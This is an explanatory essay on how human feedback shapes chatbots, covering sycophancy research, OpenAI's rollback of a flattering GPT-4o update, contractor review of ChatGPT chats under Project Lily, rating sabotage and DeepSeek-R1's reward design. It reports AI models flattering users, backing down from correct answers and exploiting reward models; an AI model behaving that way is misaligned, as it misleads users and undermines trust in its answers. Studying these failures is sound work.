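The published test was part of the best-known study of whether human feedback causes sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) began by showing that five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all sycophantic. They commented more favourably on arguments, poems and maths solutions that the user claimed to like or to have written. They often backed down when a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

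Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers in terms of 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the rater's choice from these descriptions. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

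Training can enlarge even this small preference, just as it can turn 60% of the raters' votes into 98% of the answers. Under the same assumptions, a 56% preference for the agreeable answer would become about 92%.

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and Sharma and colleagues found mixed results when they measured how optimisation affected sycophancy. Two kinds of sycophancy became less common when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to the user and repeated the user's mistakes about who had written a poem. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

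Their most quoted figure is that the reward model rated a sycophantic answer above a truthful one 95% of the time, in a test with 266 common misconceptions. The comparison was uneven because the truthful answers were bare corrections, while each sycophantic answer was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, as judged by another reward model. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually rated it higher, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the truthful explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

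The crowd workers in that test were judging answers to someone else's mistaken belief. If they chose wrongly, it was because the answer had fooled them, as in Wen's experiment. A ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-up button has a second reason to approve, because the answer agrees with their own belief.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide some evidence on how much this matters. The researchers, at Meta, point out that agreeing with a user is often right, so they had an AI model grade both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. They compared three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's, crowd workers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared answers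 for a project on diverse values. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

| Claims by the user | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
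| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Low stakes | +12.5% | +7.8% | +1.0% |
| High stakes | +2.9% | +16.3% | +1.8% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often found where agreement is appropriate, which is evidence against the simple view that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the middle column shows that real users' votes favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, and more when the stakes were high.

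This fits OpenAI's suspicion of user votes quite well, although the three collections also differ in their questions, their answers and the people who judged them. A thumbs-up may be an even worse guide than a vote in Chatbot Arena, because a ChatGPT user normally sees only one answer and can't compare it with a more candid one. Paid raters can get two answers to compare, time to read them and instructions about flattery. By 2026 the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers had instructions to mark sycophancy down.

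### What flattering advice does to people

Whether users' votes are a reasonable thing to train on depends partly on what flattery does besides making chatbots more pleasant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested its other effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with somebody and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse the participant's behaviour, at about the rate of commercial models, or to disapprove of it.

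People who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI model rather than a person, but it influenced them no less.

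These experiments had no neutral chatbot because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show whether participants liked being praised or disliked being told off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral AI, which offers several perspectives without taking sides, and its title gives the result.

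The conflicts in Cheng's live experiment were kept mild to avoid distressing anyone, so it provides little evidence about the worst harms that people have attributed to chatbots. In August 2025 CNN reported a lawsuit against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT was to blame for a teenager's suicide.

Later studies cast doubt on whether people want ever more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini system prompts telling it to put accuracy first, to be gently supportive, or to agree at almost any cost, and also tested it without such a prompt. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the version without such a prompt 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%.

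Two hundred people then discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 on a five-point scale, against 4.41 for the ordinary version. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on any of these ratings. The prompts changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have objected to how it disagreed with them.

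Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a similar result with 1,500 people and 30 decisions of the kind economists study, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, both tiny differences.

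The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together than those of people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would move apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users discount the flattery and keep the information. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the narrowing almost disappeared. This doesn't refute Cheng, because flattery about an investment is probably easier to discount than flattery about a quarrel with a friend.

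Together, these studies suggest that people prefer agreement to disapproval, but gain little when chatbots agree with them more than they already do. A reward learned from votes could still push a model past that level, which would be over-optimisation. OpenAI's A/B test doesn't show whether this happened in April, because users may have liked other things about the update.

### Votes as one cause among several

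Training the same update without the votes would have been a direct test of their effect, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports such a test. The recovery after OpenAI withdrew the update doesn't identify the cause either, because the withdrawal reversed every change at once. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

Memory is a plausible second cause. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question. This raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These increases occurred without any retraining, but the users were synthetic, so the figures don't estimate the effect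 in ordinary use.

Training can also produce flattery without human raters. In another of their experiments, Claude Opus wrote rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and an AI judge used them to reward a small Llama model. Although nobody had mentioned sycophancy, the rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, training with a rubric that emphasised the value produced more inappropriate agreement than training with one that suppressed it. The average difference was only 3 percentage points, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it. With 20 values picked at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

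The explanation that GPT-4o learned to flatter from users' votes is credible, and the data from Chatbot Arena support it. But it remains OpenAI's best guess, because OpenAI changed several things in the same release.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only roughly and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. It also planned to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily, but it did not say it would stop using votes.

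OpenAI reported much less sycophancy in its next major model, GPT-5. The system card, released in August 2025, gives the main chat model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, on a fixed set of conversations chosen because they might provoke a bad response. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

Some users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal. OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question", according to an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI retrained the model with clinicians in October, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted in conversations with people in distress.

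Independent measurements up to late 2026 are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini sided with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of questions, where an impartial model would average 50%. When a user claimed to like a piece of work, the model commented on it more favourably in about 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

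These results are compatible with OpenAI's figures because the tests measure different things. OpenAI looked for bad responses in realistic conversations, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments. A model can stop praising people excessively and still mostly give them arguments for why they are right.

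## Project Lily, 2026: the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI collects users' votes and also pays contractors to judge the answers ChatGPT gives to other people. In September, Cox (2026) described one of these projects in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the technology news site 404 Media. He had seen leaked instructions, Slack channels and real prompts, and had spoken to someone who does the work. Hundreds of contractors read what ChatGPT's users have typed, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the answers. OpenAI told Cox that it filters the conversations before contractors see them, which confirms that contractors read them.

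### How the reviewers work

A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's answers to the prompt.

Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, Lily's reviewers sometimes have information about the user. A "user memories summary" may appear above the prompt, covering what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they may live. This context should improve the ratings, since a schoolchild and an economist need different explanations of inflation, but it also means that strangers learn more about the user.

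One of the guides defines an excellent response partly by its "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), citing 404 Media's findings, reports that reviewers also look for sycophancy, condescension, emojis and stock "AI-speak", and mark down answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as human. ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

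A program could count the emojis, but a rule that separates warmth from flattery is much harder to write, and the word "appropriately" leaves that distinction to the reviewer. One reviewer complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other. If OpenAI trains a reward model on ratings from before and after such a change, the model will fit them as if raters had disagreed under a single standard, and its scores will fall somewhere between the two standards.

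The reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, so other teams presumably check it. This makes sense if another part of the reward covers accuracy, and by 2025 OpenAI was combining several rewards. Without a reward for accuracy, Lily's ratings would benefit a model more for sounding right than for being right, a weakness that Wen and colleagues demonstrated.

A developer can use ratings like these to train a reward model, or only to choose which of several finished versions of a chatbot to release. Careless ratings distort the chatbot's behaviour if they are used in training, and otherwise distort the company's choice of version.

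### What a reviewer can learn about a user

The dashboard doesn't show usernames, and OpenAI runs the conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter first. OpenAI (2026) published the model card for this filter in April. The filter is a small language model that labels every token in a single pass and masks eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's example, the filter masks the sender's name, the launch date and the phone number in an email about a product launch, but leaves the subject.

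On a standard benchmark, the released version of the filter found 98% of the personal details. The rate for Project Lily may differ, because OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version for its own work and real chats differ from the benchmark. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short texts, and says that it is "not an anonymization tool".

Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave in details of a person's job, illness or marriage, which aren't among the eight categories. If the only vet in a small town asks ChatGPT for advice about her divorce, a neighbour could recognise her even with every name removed. The guidance tells reviewers to escalate conversations that contain personal information, but a reviewer has already read them by then.

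Some users evidently don't expect a human reader, since they ask ChatGPT to keep what they write private. The person who works on the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that this happens. OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

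OpenAI had disclosed the practice in general terms. Its help article on consumer data states that authorised staff and outside service providers may access users' content to improve its models, and that OpenAI may send the providers selected portions for "data annotation". *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, explains that ChatGPT trains on people's conversations unless they opt out. A determined reader could have worked out that contractors might see a chat, but I doubt most people would take "data annotation" to mean that a stranger might read what they wrote about their divorce.

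 Google is plainer about it, with a line in its Gemini chatbot stating that humans review some saved chats.

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review, but said it reviews only the chats of users who have switched on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, though those working on personalisation may see some.

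Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to tell users when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could identify them. She relies on a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. It concerned an EU agency that had passed people's comments to a consultancy, so a court or regulator would still have to apply the reasoning to OpenAI and decide whether a help page is enough. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action in the United States, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

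### Contractors who hand the work to a chatbot

John Schulman suspected in 2024 that some raters were pasting their tasks into a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published eight days after the first Lily report, provides evidence that contractors working on OpenAI's models do this. Cox spoke to three contractors on various projects and obtained further internal documents. According to one document, such projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

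All three said the rules forbid using AI for the work, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One had used AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

Some contractors check the work of others, including for AI use. They have to do this without detection software, because their instructions describe such tools as unreliable. They can't use AI in their own work, even for translation or grammar. They look for repeated words, punctuation such as too many dashes, and work that arrives suspiciously fast. They must judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue, and must not tell the contractor why they suspect AI, since that would make it easier to hide.

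This will produce some false accusations. Suppose that one task in 20 involves AI, and that a checker notices 80% of those but also suspects 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, the checker flags 40 that involved AI and about 48 that didn't. An honest contractor who never learns the reason for the suspicion can't easily answer it. Checkers are also likely to miss some AI use, because a choice between two answers has no punctuation to inspect. The written summary and criticism give them more to examine.

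Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people for this kind of work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Cox doesn't say that this person worked on Project Lily.

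Neither report measures how common any of this is. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which could mean 1% or 20%, and the number caught may differ from the number doing it.

### What bad ratings do to the reward

If conscientious raters choose the better of two answers 84% of the time, the answers' scores differ by 1.66 under the Bradley-Terry formula. That rate is one of those that would fit the agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. The table shows what happens when some of the ratings come from people who toss a coin, or from saboteurs who judge as well as the conscientious raters but pick the answer they think is worse.

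| Share of bad ratings | Better answer wins, coin-tossers | Score gap | Better answer wins, saboteurs | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1.66 | 84% | 1.66 |
| 10% | 81% | 1.42 | 77% | 1.22 |
| 30% | 74% | 1.04 | 64% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.71 | 50% | 0 |

Random choices weaken the signal but don't change its direction. A rater who deliberately picks the worse answer does twice as much damage as one who chooses at random, because each reversed choice also cancels an honest one. Such raters reverse the reward only when they supply more than half the ratings.

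More data can make up for some of this. The number of comparisons a developer needs to detect a slight preference grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin that remains. If 30% of raters are coin-tossers, the developer needs about twice as many comparisons, and if 30% are saboteurs, about six times as many. The fourth contractor wondered whether the sabotage made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too. It probably made very little on common subjects, but it could matter on a rare one, where the same person might supply most of the ratings.

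AI-written ratings can all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose 60% of conscientious raters prefer a candid answer to a flattering one, but 30% of all ratings come from contractors who consult a chatbot that always prefers the flattering one. The candid answer's share falls to 42%, so the reward favours flattery. If those contractors had instead been raters choosing at random, the share would have been 57%, and if they had been saboteurs reversing their true preferences, it would have been 54%. Collecting more ratings from the same workforce wouldn't correct the bias.

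Hidden tests of the kind Scale AI used in 2019 would catch contractors who choose at random, who fail about half of the two-way tests, and consistent saboteurs, who fail nearly all of them. A contractor who uses a chatbot may pass comfortably, because the tests need questions with clear answers and a good model will usually get those right. That may be why the checkers have to study contractors' writing.

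The study by Bentley and colleagues showed that a chatbot's rating isn't necessarily worse than a person's. But OpenAI could get a model's rating without paying a contractor, and it would then know which ratings came from a model. People on Project Lily are supposed to notice what chatbots get wrong about tone, so asking a chatbot to do the rating defeats much of the purpose.

Cox connects the practice to "model collapse", the deterioration of models trained on AI-generated text. That concern applies best when contractors write text for a model to imitate. A rating only selects among answers the model has already written, so the more direct danger is that the new model learns the old one's preferences.

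### Pay and pressure

Tech Times UK reports that Lily's reviewers earn more than $50 an hour for work that one of them called "very rote". Raters of Google's AI products have earned far less. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that generalists working through the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, and "super raters", who have more specialised knowledge, at $21. One worker said the time allowed for a task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which they had to read, check and rate around 500 words per response.

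Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters. It said the ratings are one of many data points for measuring how well its systems work, and don't directly affect its models. If so, these raters were testing Google's models more than training them, though hurried tests can still mislead a company about how well its models work.

The Washington Post reported in 2023 on people in the Philippines who did tasks for Remotasks, a platform Scale AI owned. Of 36 freelancers the newspaper interviewed, all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for work they had finished. Scale said that delays or interruptions to payments were "exceedingly rare".

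TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling text for OpenAI. They read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hatred and marked which kind of harm each contained, so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such text. TIME's report is the best-known investigation of pay in this industry, and people often cite it as a description of RLHF, but the workers weren't comparing a chatbot's answers.

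Their labels helped determine what the filter would catch, but we can learn little from them about why ChatGPT writes the way it does. The work was much more distressing than most preference comparisons. Workers told TIME that it had scarred them mentally. Sama disputed the workload they described and said it had offered counselling. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

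### Scale AI loses its place in the middle

Scale AI started in 2016 by labelling data, mostly images, for companies developing self-driving cars. Its work for OpenAI on GPT-2 and InstructGPT gave it an early place in a market that grew enormously after ChatGPT's release. Its 2024 revenue was about $870 million, according to Reuters.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, and Alexandr Wang left Scale to lead Meta's AI work. This created a problem for Scale's other customers, because a company that supplies raters sees the prompts, the instructions and the answers being compared, and can learn from them what a developer is working on and where its models are weak. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI said it had been winding down its work with Scale before the deal. About a month after the investment, Scale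 cut roughly 14% of its staff.

Scale's competitors were already strong. Surge AI, which had grown without outside investors, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters, so it had overtaken Scale in revenue before Meta's investment. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting service that used AI to match people with jobs, then started finding doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to train and test models. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025.

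Mercor's rise reflects developers' growing need for expert raters. Almost anyone could tell which of two GPT-2 sentences was happier, but when a model drafts a contract or diagnoses a rare disease, a layperson can't reliably tell which of two answers is better. The shift is incomplete, though. Lily's reviewers are paid well to judge tone, which takes attention more than a professional qualification.

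Some developers have used their own staff. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes Meta drafting elite engineers to label data in a unit of 6,500 people. By June they were in open revolt, and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Meta evidently still needed its own engineers' judgement, even though it owned almost half of Scale.

Scale is now moving towards building AI systems for large companies and governments. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its chief executive. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale's applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (Sina Finance, 2026) lists Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of Defense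 among Scale's customers. Wang is still Scale's chairman and is also Meta's chief AI officer. The $29 billion valuation usually given for Scale is based on the price Meta paid in 2025 and doesn't reflect later events.

In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which helps AI labs refine and evaluate their models. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among those labs. This seems to conflict with the reports that they were leaving, unless some of the work continued or resumed. Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees by the middle of the year and was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue. A spokesperson said it was still investing in the data business and was restructuring the team to serve its customers' "evolving needs".

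## DeepSeek-R1, 2025: training with automatic checks in place of raters

A program can easily check whether the answer to a maths problem is right, but not whether a reply is appropriately warm, which is why OpenAI pays people to judge warmth. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose reinforcement learning relied entirely on automatic checks of this kind. R1-Zero became very good at problems with definite answers but made a poor assistant, and DeepSeek brought preferences back into the training of DeepSeek-R1, the version it meant people to use.

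### Rewards from an answer key

DeepSeek began with a base model of 671 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company skipped supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that imitating people would limit the model. Written solutions often leave out the parts where the writer checks a step or abandons an approach.

The company's training data for reasoning included about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. For a maths problem, the model earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. Programs had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in separately marked sections, but the content of the reasoning had no effect on the reward.

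This is a verifiable reward, and it needs no rater to look at the model's answers. People still decide what the check covers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it couldn't easily check them automatically. For 7,655 programming contest problems it used to prepare R1, the official tests weren't public, so it had a model write candidate tests. It discarded tests that gave wrong results on known correct programs, then selected those that caught known faulty programs.

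### Four attempts at one problem

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the relative of PPO that does without a value model. Predicting the final reward partway through an answer, as a value model must, is particularly hard for long reasoning, since the policy may later correct or contradict what it has written so far. GRPO avoids the prediction by having the model attempt the same problem several times and comparing the results:

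advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts and gets one right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempt more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable.

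| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, while a problem that the model always or never solves has none. The format reward also stops having an effect once every attempt follows the format, because it raises every attempt's total reward and the average equally.

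DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 32 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT made during its reinforcement learning. The base model's ability still matters a great deal, because if it solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, all 16 attempts will nearly always fail.

DeepSeek used a weak KL penalty to limit the model's drift from a reference copy, and it replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move much further from its starting point than InstructGPT could. This would be risky with a learned reward model, which DeepSeek avoided at this stage because it had seen models exploit such reward models in long training runs.

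GRPO was probably not essential. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a smaller model, PPO did much worse with a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning.

### Better at maths, harder to read

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, an assistant the company had made from the same base model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%.

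The AIME problems could have appeared in the pretraining text, which ran to July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but acknowledges this wouldn't catch paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after that date, which is a cleaner test.

The model also learned to write much longer solutions, and used words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" five to seven times as often as at the start. In a passage that DeepSeek calls an "aha moment", R1-Zero stopped partway through solving an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started to re-examine its work. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and accuracy and length both jumped, so the higher limit may partly explain the more frequent use of "wait".

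R1-Zero's reward depended only on the answer and its format, and the side effects were what we would expect. The model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one solution, since a correct answer earned the same reward in any mixture of languages. Its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in Nature that September, concludes that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, "a reliable verifier" and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. The evidence is strong for problems with an answer key, and it shows that training can greatly change what a model does without using raters' preferences.

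R1-Zero may still have relied on human examples to learn to reason. DeepSeek notes that its base model was trained on a lot of mathematical and programming text, which probably let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some of the web pages in the training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned something from assistants trained on human feedback before its own reinforcement learning began.

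### Where preferences came back

To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and used four stages:

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions and had people rewrite some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on these examples.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language.
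3. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 examples of reasoning, keeping only correct answers, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It then fine-tuned the base model afresh on all of them.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, combining automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Human preferences influenced the training at several points. The language reward slightly lowered performance on programming, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. People had also shaped R1's habit of reasoning as "I", which DeepSeek chose because users find it engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style mostly reflects the company's own engineering and may make users trust the model too much.

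The preferences for helpfulness came from a model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared pairs of answers. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs on which the model had a clear preference. Because a model may favour whichever answer comes first, DeepSeek had it judge each pair four times, with the order chosen at random, and averaged the judgements. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, to avoid teaching the reward model that longer is better. It trained a second reward model, for harmlessness, on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

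The preference rewards were useful only for a short period of training. DeepSeek added them for just the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. With more training on them, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests, another example of over-optimisation.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | R1, stage 2 | R1, stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
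| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard, preferred answers | 85.5 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage hardly changed the AIME score but considerably raised the scores on both tests of preferred answers. These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of the preference reward, because a model judges both tests and DeepSeek had collected its preference data using Arena-Hard's own prompt format. But real users also liked R1, which shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking in January 2025.

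R1 is good evidence for a division of labour. Automatic checks produced most of the gain in maths. Examples and preferences made the model pleasant and useful to talk to, though the preferences didn't have to come directly from people.

### Reinforcement learning grows larger than pretraining

An AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* calls R1 "quite influential" in the work on reinforcement learning that followed. The amount of computing has since changed enormously. Lambert compares how long developers kept their processors busy with each kind of training, measured in GPU-hours:

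| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (Reflection AI), October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines), November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

The pretraining figure for Inkling is Lambert's estimate. He points out that reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses the processors less fully, so its share of the actual calculations is smaller. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at its tasks in four weeks. Many such tasks take place in environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can use tools and a grader can inspect the result.

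How much of this training still uses human preferences isn't publicly known. The SemiAnalysis estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their computing power don't separate preferences from automatic checks. The share would also be hard to define, because Lambert says several developers now train separate specialist models for different subjects, then train one final model to learn from all of them. A preference used to train one specialist could affect the final model without appearing in its last stage of training. Computing power is also a poor measure of influence, since 400 steps made a large difference to how R1 answered.

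### Principles in place of raters

When there is no answer key, developers can have a model apply written principles. The approach goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes training an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. A model then used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices took the place of raters' choices in reinforcement learning. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness, so the method replaced only part of RLHF.

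One motive was that Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on raters' judgements of harm, had tended to be evasive. Another was speed. Developers who change what they want from raters may have to collect thousands of new comparisons, whereas with a constitution they can edit the text and have the model compare the answers again.

Anthropic later used a similar method to give its Claude models a personality. Amanda Askell, a lead researcher on Claude's character, described the steps in an interview quoted in Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products*. Researchers write down a trait, and the model invents questions that might bring it out, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. Askell calls this Constitutional AI "without any human data". But Anthropic has also said the process depends on researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model. A few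 researchers who write the traits and inspect the results can therefore have more influence than thousands of raters who each judge a few answers.

### A rubric for every question

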